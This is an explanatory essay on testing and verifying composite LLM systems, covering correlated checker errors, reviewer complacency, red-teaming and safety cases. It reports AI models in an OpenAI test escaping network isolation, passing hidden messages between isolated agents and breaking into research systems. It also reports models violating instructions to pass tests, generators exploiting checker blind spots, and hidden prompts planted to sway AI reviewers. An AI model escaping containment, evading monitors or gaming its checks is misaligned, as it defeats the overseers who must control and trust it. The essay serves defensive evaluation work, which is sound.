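Showing a verifier an earlier verdict can have the same effect. Suppose two of the shop's verifiers each miss 20% of bad drafts and make independent errors, so that 4% get past both. Now suppose the second verifier sees that the first has approved a draft and copies that approval half the time. It will accept 60% of the bad drafts that reach it (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), so 12% will get past both verifiers instead of 4%.

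*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures observed when agents estimated probabilities together. In one case, the agents criticised each other's views and a correct minority view disappeared. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and later agents reported a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. These are single cases, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

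People can also exploit the weakness deliberately. In 2025, researchers at 14 universities were found to have hidden instructions in their own papers, in invisible white text, telling AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, 2026) cite this among their reasons for advising against letting an AI judge alone decide anything important. They recommend deterministic checks outside the model, which persuasive text cannot influence. However, someone has to specify the rule for such a check, and no one has a rule for judging whether a paper is good.

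When only a model can judge a draft, the developer can hide the generator's explanation and any earlier verdicts from the verifier. The verifier then has to work out more for itself, which takes more computation. It may also reject good drafts because it didn't see the information that justified them, such as an earlier message in which a customer described a leak.

### Training a generator against its checker

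Developers often use a checker's verdicts to improve the generator, for instance by retraining it on the drafts the checker accepted. This works very well if the checker is good, but if the checker consistently misses a certain kind of error, the same training makes the generator produce more errors of that kind.

The odds rule for checks shows why. Suppose that for some question the generator's odds of being right are *o* to 1, and that the verifier accepts right drafts with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *p*. Among accepted drafts, the odds are *o* × *t*/*p*. If training makes the generator reproduce the accepted drafts exactly, these become its new odds, and after *n* rounds

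odds of a right draft = *o* × (*t*/*p*)^*n*

On most questions *t*/*p* is 4.9 for the shop's verifier, so each round helps. But imagine that the policy allows returns of opened headphones, and the verifier misreads it as forbidding them. It accepts every draft that wrongly refuses such a return, and only 30% of those that correctly allow it. The generator starts out right 90% of the time:

| Rounds of training | Wrong drafts | Drafts the verifier accepts |
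|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 37% |
| 1 | 27% | 49% |
| 2 | 55% | 69% |
| 3 | 80% | 86% |

The acceptance rate more than doubles while the generator gets steadily worse. A developer who looked only at the verifier's results would think the training had succeeded. Real training is less exact, but it tends to push the generator in the same direction. Retrying until the verifier accepts also favours errors the verifier misses, although it leaves the generator unchanged.

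In the nearest measured case, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a generator, and its users received far more wrong answers than the checker's verdicts suggested. The experiment doesn't separate errors the generator learned in retraining from errors the checker would have missed anyway. *ImpossibleBench* gives cleaner evidence that models will violate instructions to pass a test. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated this behaviour, but it also deprives the generator of useful feedback.

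Another remedy is to keep a set of answers that people have marked, and never train on it. A growing gap between the checker's verdicts and the human marks would show that the generator was learning to exploit the checker's errors. The marking costs money, and the set gradually becomes less useful if developers keep choosing whichever version of the generator scores best on it.

### People who relax because a check exists

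Employees who know that a verifier has approved a draft may read it less carefully. This can cancel out the benefit of the verifier. Let *m* be the share of bad drafts that employees miss when they are the only check, *m*′ the share they miss once they rely on a verifier, and *p* the verifier's false acceptance rate. More bad drafts get through than before if

*p* × *m*′ > *m*

If employees used to miss 30% of bad drafts and now miss 80% of those that reach them, the shop is worse off whenever the verifier lets through more than 37.5% of bad drafts. The shop's verifier lets through 20%, so only 16% would get past both. The verifier would still help, but much less than if employees had stayed alert.

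Evidence that businesses rely on such checks is easier to find than evidence that the checks make people careless. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that UK business leaders use one AI to check another's facts even though they know that AI makes mistakes. In the GWI survey behind the article, 56% of leaders had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading, and 26% reported financial losses as a result. These figures show that errors reach important decisions, but to show that a second AI made anyone less careful, a study would have to compare people who knew about a checker with people who didn't.

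Other surveys suggest that people review AI output inconsistently. *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that, of 75 senior UK marketing leaders, only 27% always reviewed AI output before using it, and 12% rarely or almost never did. Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission requests, but they were at least asked each time. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* warns that superficial monitoring could make unreliable systems look more trustworthy, which would give reviewers even less reason to check them closely.

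A developer can counter this by mixing known bad drafts into the ones employees review and telling them how many they caught. The main drawback is the extra time this takes. Brightmine's *AI mistrust costing businesses £29bn* describes a survey by the AI company UnlikelyAI, which found that staff already spend two and a half hours a week checking or redoing AI work, or about 7% of a 37.5-hour week.

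### Agents that stop checking each other

AI agents also check a partner's work less when that partner has a good record. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a survival game. Each of four agents solves one arithmetic puzzle, and together the four answers form a password. An agent can pay a coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it itself, or it can volunteer a full password. The right password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers in a round, one agent dies at random. Three of the agents ran the model being tested. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it gave wrong answers.

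Chen compared each model with a version of itself with no memory of earlier games. When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by about 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3.

If a verifier in a real system behaved like this, its false acceptance rate would rise after testing. Suppose the shop's verifier catches 80% of the bad drafts it examines but examines 73% fewer drafts (the same drop as for Opus) once the generator has a good record. It would then catch only about 22% of all bad drafts, and its false acceptance rate would rise from 20% to 78%. Checking does pick up again after a failure, but by then the errors have happened. When the scripted teammate gave two wrong answers after three reliable games, Opus went back up to 2.5 checks a game.

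After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly checked the teammate that had been wrong, while the two Claude models rechecked the whole team, including agents that had never made a mistake. Two failures in a row caused much more suspicion than two spread apart.

Chen concludes that "mandated maximal checking," or making every agent check everything, "is not a safety policy." Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to checking everything, making between five and six checks a game even when its teammate was always right, and it had the lowest score in every scenario. In the scenarios with failures, 99% of its deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered.

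The conclusion is reasonable where delay is harmful, but the game was designed to make it harmful. Flash's caution did avoid the danger that checking is meant to prevent. Based on Chen's survival figures, wrong passwords killed only about 0.6% of its agents per game, compared with 5% for GPT-5.1, though Flash also volunteered about half as often. Its policy might work better in a task where a wrong action does far more harm than waiting. Flash was also one of the two smaller models, and Chen never forced a more capable model to check more, so weaker reasoning could explain part of Flash's poor score. Each condition had only five or ten runs.

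The simplest remedy is to let ordinary code decide when a check runs. The shop's refund cap applies to every payment, however reliable the generator has been. If a check is slow or expensive, the code could instead run it on a fixed share of cases chosen at random, which saves time and money but lets some errors through. Chen suggests measuring, before deployment, how each model's checking changes, and then logging which agents check which.

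### Does a single model hide the same failures?

A defender of composite systems could reply that a single model has equivalent failures inside it, where they are harder to find and repair. Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy supports the first claim. A single agent could also fail to follow the task's requirements, repeat steps, lose context, not recognise that the task is finished or act against its own reasoning, and these types together make up 55.9% of the recorded failures. Only two of the 14 types, withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input, strictly need more than one agent, and they account for less than 3%. But Cemri and colleagues did not run single agents on the same tasks, so their study can't show whether dividing the work made the failures that single agents can also have more or less common.

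Single models also leak secrets. Serpa and colleagues gave 363 models a secret code and told them to protect it, and 296 revealed it at least once under persistent attack. A model can leak information even when it refuses to reveal a secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that harmless answers still carry some information about the secret. Removing the shop's address filter would therefore not make its customers' data private. It is safer to keep the data away from the model, as the Berkeley essay argued when discussing file permissions.

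Developers also train single models against checkers, such as human raters and automatic graders, and a model can learn the checkers' blind spots in the same way. Removing the checker when the product ships does not undo that training.

The reply is weaker in two respects. First, a composite system still contains its models and any failures hidden in them, so combining components helps only if it prevents more failures than it adds. Second, some of the new failures have no equivalent in a single model. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that a filter that compares users' requests can reveal one user's requests to another, which a model that handles each request separately cannot do.

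Composite systems have a clearer advantage in repair. A developer could find the phone agent's missing message because the system recorded the text the agents exchanged. The developer could add the username format to that agent's instructions, and could correct the shop's confusion of dollars and cents with one line of code. If a single model made that mistake internally, its developer could only change its instructions or retrain it, then test whether the mistake was gone. Finding a fault in the records still takes work. The experts who read the first 150 records for Cemri and colleagues each spent more than 20 hours on them.

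## How should a composite system be tested?

Testing the shop's generator and payment code separately would miss the confusion between dollars and cents. Separate tests can also miss ways to bypass a part and errors that several checkers share. A developer therefore has to test the whole system as well as its parts.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved a route of this kind. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models taking a cybersecurity test were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online through an internal service for fetching software packages. They also wrote files to this service to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated from each other. The models broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. The service could have passed every test of whether it delivered the right packages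 without revealing this route.

A fuller test programme has five steps:

1. Measure each checker on the current generator's own errors, and report both error rates.
2. Record which errors get past several checkers.
3. Test the whole system, remove each part in turn, and compare the results with a single model given the same computing budget.
4. Make parts fail on purpose.
5. Have people who know the design attack it.

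### Measuring a checker on real errors

The shop would measure its verifier by having employees mark a random sample of drafts as good or bad without seeing the verifier's verdicts. This is slow because only 5% of the drafts are bad, so the shop would have to mark about 2,000 to find 100 bad ones. Marking only the drafts that the verifier rejected would be quicker, but it would miss the bad drafts that got through. In the original example, the verifier rejected 59 of every 1,000 drafts. Marking those would reveal the 19 good drafts blocked by mistake, but not the 10 bad drafts among the 941 that the verifier passed.

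Small samples also give rough estimates. If the verifier accepts 10 of 50 bad drafts, its measured false acceptance rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 34%.

Planting errors in good drafts takes less work, because the tester already knows which drafts are bad. However, a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make. Han, who modelled how later checks catch less, therefore recommends measuring the verifier only on its own generator's errors. The medical image models that favoured their own wrong answers are a good reason to follow this advice. Planted errors are still useful for serious mistakes that are too rare to collect, such as a draft that gives out another customer's address, but the shop should report those results separately.

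### Better judgement or more rejections?

A checker can catch more errors just by rejecting more of everything. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, August 2026; a different Han) measured this with checkers that review an agent's planned actions before they run. One set of tasks came from a simulated retail service, where an agent looks up and changes orders. The researchers replaced one action in each correct plan with a wrong one that the shop's database would still accept, such as exchanging an item for a version the customer had not requested. Each faulty plan had a correct counterpart that differed only in that action. The checkers then reviewed the last one, two, three, five or eight actions at once.

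The paper scores a checker by its informedness:

informedness = share of bad plans rejected − share of good plans rejected

This is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that rejects everything. The main checker, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had these results on the retail tasks:

| Actions reviewed at once | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 |
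| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 |

A developer who counted only the errors caught would choose to review eight actions at once, even though the checker rejected almost everything at that setting. All six checkers, including much stronger ones, did best when reviewing one or two actions. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 98.5% of the errors and rejected 3.2% of the good plans when it reviewed one action, but rejected every plan when it reviewed eight.

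Much of the problem was missing information. When a verifier reviews eight actions before any of them has run, it doesn't have the result of the order lookup that a later action depends on. When the researchers gave Llama the recorded results of the earlier actions, it rejected 29.0% of good eight-action plans, down from 93.5%. This is a reason for the shop to give the verifier the result of each action before it approves the next.

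The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the main test used only 31 correct retail plans and its errors were planted. Smaller tests on natural errors confirmed that longer reviews catch more errors, but did not confirm that informedness is highest for short reviews. Han and colleagues also found that the main checker rejected good plans written by a model only about a third as often as it rejected the ideal plans in the main test. A developer should therefore collect both good and bad examples from the generator in use.

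Informedness has its own weakness, because it gives the two error rates equal weight even when good drafts are far more common. The shop's stricter threshold has an informedness of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the looser one, even though it blocks far more good drafts. The paper's weighted version takes this into account:

value = share of bad rejected − *w* × share of good rejected

*w* is the ratio of good drafts to bad ones, multiplied by the cost of blocking a good draft and divided by the cost of missing a bad one. If the two mistakes cost the same, *w* is 19 for the shop. The looser threshold then scores 0.80 − 19 × 0.02 = 0.42, and the stricter one scores −0.98, below the zero the shop would get by accepting everything.

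Both thresholds belong to the same verifier, so neither score shows whether a new verifier would have better judgement. To find out, the shop can measure how often a verifier gives a random bad draft a higher suspicion score than a random good one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. In the retail tasks, this rate was lower at eight actions than at two for every verifier, so adjusting the threshold could not have restored their performance. In a second set of tasks, which involved several apps, the rate didn't clearly fall for most verifiers, so a shifting threshold may have caused much of the problem there.

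### Recording joint failures

A live system usually stops at the first rejection, so its records don't show what later checkers would have decided. In a test, the shop should run every checker on every draft and save all the verdicts. The joint failure formula then gives the error correlation for any two checkers, such as the verifier and an employee.

For repeated calls to one verifier, two verdicts on each bad draft are enough to estimate the correlation. Let *m* be the share of all verdicts that accept, and *j* the share of bad drafts that both verdicts accept. Han gives the estimate as

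correlation = (*j* − *m*²) ÷ (*m*(1 − *m*))

Suppose the shop runs its verifier twice on 100 bad drafts. Both calls accept 11 of them, exactly one call accepts 18, and neither accepts the other 71. Then *m* is (2 × 11 + 18)/200, or 0.20, and *j* is 0.11. The correlation is (0.11 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.44. A bad draft that the first call accepts has a 55% chance of being accepted by the second (0.11/0.20), compared with 20% if the calls were independent. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same draft, the correlation is 1 and the second call catches no additional errors.

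Two verdicts per draft aren't enough to tell whether the verifier has a blind spot. The shop's counts would fit a verifier that always accepts 10 of the 100 bad drafts and accepts each of the others one time in nine. They would also fit a verifier whose chance of accepting a bad draft varies smoothly from draft to draft, following a Beta distribution. With ten calls per draft, about 10 bad drafts would pass all ten calls in the first case and about 2 in the second.

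Distinguishing errors the checker always misses from those it almost always misses requires many verdicts on the same draft. One of Han's simulations compared a checker that always missed a tenth of the errors with one that missed that tenth 97% of the time. The results looked almost identical with five verdicts per error and clearly different with 50. With 1,000 verdicts, the shop can check 500 bad drafts twice each to estimate the correlation, or 20 drafts 50 times each to look for a blind spot, but it can't do both well.

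The method has worked in simulations, where it estimated a correlation of 0.274 from two verdicts on each of 4,000 errors, when the true value was 0.30. Han had not yet applied it to a real generator and verifier. A developer can test it by fitting the model to two or three calls, predicting how many errors will survive five or ten, and then making the extra calls to check the prediction.

### When can test results be multiplied?

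In this example, multiplying the verifier's 20% false acceptance rate by itself predicts that 4% of bad drafts will get past two calls, when the true figure is 11%. The multiplication that always works is

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses an error that got past the first

For the shop, this is 20% × 55%, or 11%. So a developer can multiply the rates if the second was measured on errors that the first checker missed. Multiplying rates from separate tests is safe only if the developer has good reason to think the failures are independent. For instance, if code picks a tenth of all drafts at random for an employee to read, a draft's chance of being picked doesn't depend on whether the verifier missed an error in it. The developer can also multiply when a check may be perfect, like the refund cap, provided the rate used for that check is the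 probability that it has a fault.

Measuring how often the second checker misses errors that got past the first doesn't save much testing. If the first checker misses one error in 1,000, a tester needs about 3 million real errors to collect 3,000 that it missed. The tester could instead plant errors similar to those the first checker has missed, but would then have to argue that the planted errors are just as hard to catch.

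Multiplying two upper limits also reduces confidence in the result. If each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 10%.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

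(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

upper limit on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1 request in 100. To claim fewer than 1 in a million, the shop would need about 3 million trials without a failure. At one trial a second, a computer could run them in 35 days. But an employee who spent a minute marking each result would need 50,000 hours.

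One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. A developer who finds a failure, fixes it and reports only the clean trials overstates the evidence. The fix also changes the system, so the count should start again unless there is a good argument that the earlier results still apply.

The trials have to resemble real use. If the shop tests its assistant on requests from October, the result may not hold in January, when people return Christmas presents bought in November.

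Test cases also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same case are not. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested a method that checks whether a model's answer is genuine by comparing it with a fresh answer to the same question. The test used 15 questions with three answers each, which gave 45 pairs of honest answers, and the method wrongly rejected one pair. If each pair counts as a separate case, the error rate is 2.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 11.6%. But the three pairs for each question are related. If each question counts as one case instead, the error rate is 1 in 15, or 6.7%, with a wider interval of 1.2% to 29.8%.

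### Outputs that vary from run to run

The shop still has to repeat cases, because its generator may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it runs 100 cases ten times each and finds 50 failures. Five cases may fail every time, or every case may fail about one time in 20. The average is 5% either way, but in the first situation the shop should look for a specific misunderstanding, while in the second a retry or another check is more likely to help. The shop should therefore report how many cases ever fail as well as the average. If a case fails one time in 20, the shop has to run it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

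Some of the variation can come from the test itself. In an early run, Alimoğlu found that two honest answers to one question scored 0.95 apart, on a scale where answers with the same meaning score close to 0. The software had picked up settings from the computer it ran on. Alimoğlu then fixed the instructions and recorded the exact version of the model, because the supplier's short name for it could later refer to another version.

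If two acceptable answers can differ in wording, the tester also needs a rule for deciding when they differ too much. Alimoğlu ran the model again several times and accepted an answer if its median distance from the new answers was below a threshold. One fixed threshold rejected 104 of 105 answers that belonged to other questions, but it accepted made-up answers to the same question in 27 of 29 trials, even with five new runs. More runs make the measured distance more precise, but they don't help if the threshold is too high. A threshold based on how much the new answers differed from each other caught 19 of the 29, while the best fixed threshold that also rejected no honest answers caught 9.

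For the shop, similarity to an earlier reply is a poor measure of correctness. "You have 30 days to return it" and "You have 90 days to return it" are nearly the same sentence. The test should extract the number of days and compare it with the policy.

### Cases with no known right answer

If the policy doesn't cover a case, such as the heater that a customer's late father ordered, nobody can mark a reply as right or wrong. The shop can still test whether the assistant recognises such cases and passes them to an employee. It can also ask several employees to judge the same drafts separately. If they often disagree, the policy needs a clearer rule, and a single accuracy figure for the verifier on those drafts would be misleading.

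Other tests compare the system's answers with one another. For example, a refund decision should stay the same if only the customer's name changes, but it should change if the delivery date moves from six weeks ago to six months ago. The test with pairs of opposite claims works similarly. These comparisons can expose errors without an answer key, but a system that always misreads the policy in the same way will pass them.

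### Removing parts

Once the shop has tested the whole assistant, it can run the same requests with one part switched off. Suppose it has added code that compares the delivery date with the refund period. These numbers are invented, for 1,000 requests that lead to 50 bad drafts:

| Version | Bad drafts sent | Good drafts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier and date check | 8 | 20 |
| Verifier only | 10 | 19 |
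| Date check only | 30 | 1 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |
| Single model with the same computing budget | 15 | 0 |

The date check catches 20 bad drafts on its own, but the verifier also catches 18 of them, so removing the date check lets only two more through. If the verifier became worse, the date check would become much more valuable. When two parts overlap this much, the developer should also test the system with both removed.

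The two extra drafts are also weak evidence that the date check helps. Both versions handled the same requests, so the comparison depends on the cases where their results differ. If the check made no difference, two differing cases would both favour the same version half the time, but six would all favour the same version only about 3% of the time.

Removing the refund cap would probably not change the results of this test, because the generator might not request more than $100 in any of the 1,000 cases. The shop may still need the cap. To see what the cap contributes, a tester has to send it a $150 refund request.

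The last row of the table compares the system with the alternative its developer could have chosen. If the verifier uses as much computing as the generator, the single model should get twice its usual amount of computing, perhaps to reason for longer or to draft and revise its answer. In this example, the composite system sends seven fewer bad drafts than the single model and blocks 20 more good ones. It is the better choice if a bad draft does more than about three times as much harm as a blocked good one. Without this comparison, a developer might credit the extra parts with an improvement that came from the extra computing.

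Published comparisons rarely do this fully. Song, for example, gave each pair of reviewers the same number of calls but didn't match their computing use, as the paper notes. A fair comparison also needs some effort to improve the single model's instructions, since the developer has presumably spent weeks tuning the composite system.

### Making parts fail

Ordinary tests mostly measure a system when all its parts are working. The shop also needs to know what happens when they are not:

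| Fault | Safe response | Dangerous response |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier doesn't answer in time | Hold the draft or pass it to an employee | Treat the lack of an objection as approval |
| A new phone service sends payments by another route | The refund function still applies the cap | The payment goes out unchecked |
| A supplier replaces the generator | Measure the checkers again on the new model's errors | Keep using the old error rates |

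The first fault, which is easy to overlook, is recording a failed review as one that found no errors. Song audited the records of the review experiment and found that the software had done this for 14 of the 540 sessions with outside models, which had crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output. This mistake makes a reviewer look worse than it is in an experiment, and in a live system it would treat a crash as an approval.

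If a checker has a false acceptance rate of *p* when it runs, and the system skips it in a share *d* of cases, the real rate is

*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)

Skipping the shop's verifier 1% of the time would raise the share of errors that get through only from 20% to 20.8%. But if a checker normally misses one error in 1,000, skipping it 1% of the time would raise that share about 11-fold, to 1.1%. The formula assumes that outages are unrelated to errors. If long, complicated messages both slow the verifier down and cause the generator to make more errors, the real rate will be higher. An attacker could also send such messages deliberately.

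OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for stopping models in the company's research infrastructure. The models' output also halts if the stopping system goes down. This is the safer design, but a fault in the stopping system can interrupt useful work. The shop might use this design for refunds and still let the assistant answer questions about opening hours during an outage.

Tests of a stopping system should time the whole response, including how long people and monitors take to decide to intervene. Control Room halts output within 35 seconds, but only after that decision. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured service that looks up internet addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that.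 A test that started timing when somebody pressed the stop button would have missed nearly all of the delay.

### Testers who know the design

The shop should tell its testers from the start how the system works, including the verifier's instructions and threshold, because attackers may eventually learn these details. An outsider might spend days trying to persuade the shop's assistant to pay out $300, while someone who knows that the cap applies to each payment separately would ask for three refunds of $100. The shop should also give testers specific goals, such as getting a refund on an item the policy excludes or obtaining another customer's address.

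Testers must be free to adapt their methods to the defence. Shkolnikov's defence against hidden instructions stopped fewer attacks when testers did this. After a developer fixes a weakness, testers should attack the new version too, because a fix that blocks the old attack may not block a slight variation of it. One group's failure to find a weakness is limited evidence that none exists. Experts outside Anthropic's contest broke a filter design that the contestants had not fully defeated.

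The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to these results because an attacker's attempts are neither independent nor representative of ordinary requests, and an attack that works once may work every time. A useful report would describe what the testers knew, how long they worked, which tools they had and the most harmful result they achieved. For example, a reader can assess the claim "Two people with the source code found no way to exceed the cap in 100 hours", although it doesn't give a probability of failure.

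AI models can do some of this work continuously. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has groups of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems it uses for training. This tests the isolation against the kind of attacker it is meant to contain, although people may still think of routes the models don't try.

Some defences can limit what an attacker gains from knowing the design. In Alimoğlu's variable threshold, the system generates the answers used for comparison only after the attacker has submitted a fake, so the attacker can't tailor the fake precisely to them. The method caught 11 of 15 fakes made to defeat it. The shop could do something similar by choosing some of its extra checks at random after the generator has written a draft.

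### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out five steps for safeguards against deliberate misuse. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent, describe the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The first step includes stating which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* accompanies a worked example of a safety case for such safeguards.

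The same approach suits ordinary mistakes. The shop's safety case might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2% of replies contradict the policy | Employees marked 941 replies that had passed the verifier and found 10 bad ones, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% | A new generator, a new policy or a different mix of questions |
| No single payment exceeds $100 | A proof about the refund function, and a review of every route to the payment service | A new route that bypasses the function |
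| No reply goes out if the verifier fails | Forced failures at every point where the system calls the verifier | A software update that changes how it handles errors |
| Customers can't get other customers' records | The document search covers only the customer's own orders, and testers who knew the design could not get around this | A new attack, or a change to the search |

The evidence would not support a claim of fewer than 1% bad replies, even though the measured rate is only slightly above that. The second claim also does not cover repeated payments, so the shop would need a separate claim about the total refunded on each order. Writing the argument down makes such gaps easier to see, but it can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought of. In OpenAI's July incident, a safety case would have helped only if somebody had asked what else the package service could do.

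The last column shows when the shop has to test again. Some of the changes that require a new test happen outside the company. In October 2024 guidance, AISI noted that new software for building agents, or a newly discovered way around safeguards, can give users abilities that earlier tests did not find. AISI's later guidance has a separate category for safeguards that keep the others effective over time. For the shop, this might mean marking a fresh sample of replies every month.

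OpenAI began moving towards safety cases for its own models in 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, described them as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". It argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

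In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to release. A model must pass a review of its behaviour and the safeguards around it before employees can use it in their ordinary work, and another before public release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says it will stop training or postpone a release if the evidence falls short. The evidence the company needs changes with the stage. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on training alone to prevent harm. After release it relies more on the model's training, on classifiers that block misuse and on investigating users afterwards.

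Each layer is meant to catch failures that the others miss, so the argument for safety depends on how often the layers fail together. The September incident is useful evidence on this because isolation failed and, although monitoring detected the problem, the job still ran for hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two seemingly independent layers. Joint tests of the kind described above could check whether those two layers really are independent.

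### What outside assessors need to see

OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviews some of these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The organisation that wants to release a model therefore also judges whether the evidence is good enough. AISI recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's evidence. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the July incident.

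Outside assessors need access to the version that people will use, with the same models, instructions, thresholds and routes between parts, because testing the generator alone would not show what the checkers block. Testing through the public product would not show which part blocked an output, so assessors also need a copy in which they can switch parts off and make them fail. They should choose some of the test cases themselves, because a developer who has worked with the same cases for months may have tuned the system to them.

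Assessors need the raw records as well as the summary. The records should include failed calls, test rounds that went badly, and rejected outputs, since the number of errors that reach users doesn't show how many the checkers stopped, as with Waymo's crash figures. In Song's audit, the script that wrote the original files for one set of reviews already contained 92% of the findings word for word, so Song could not confirm that the findings were unedited model output and excluded the whole set. An assessor who saw only the average score could not have discovered this.

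Some of this information could help attackers or competitors, and AISI accepts that developers need not share every commercially sensitive detail with everyone involved. An assessor who can't read the verifier's instructions can still measure both its error rates if the developer provides the drafts the verifier accepted as well as those it rejected.
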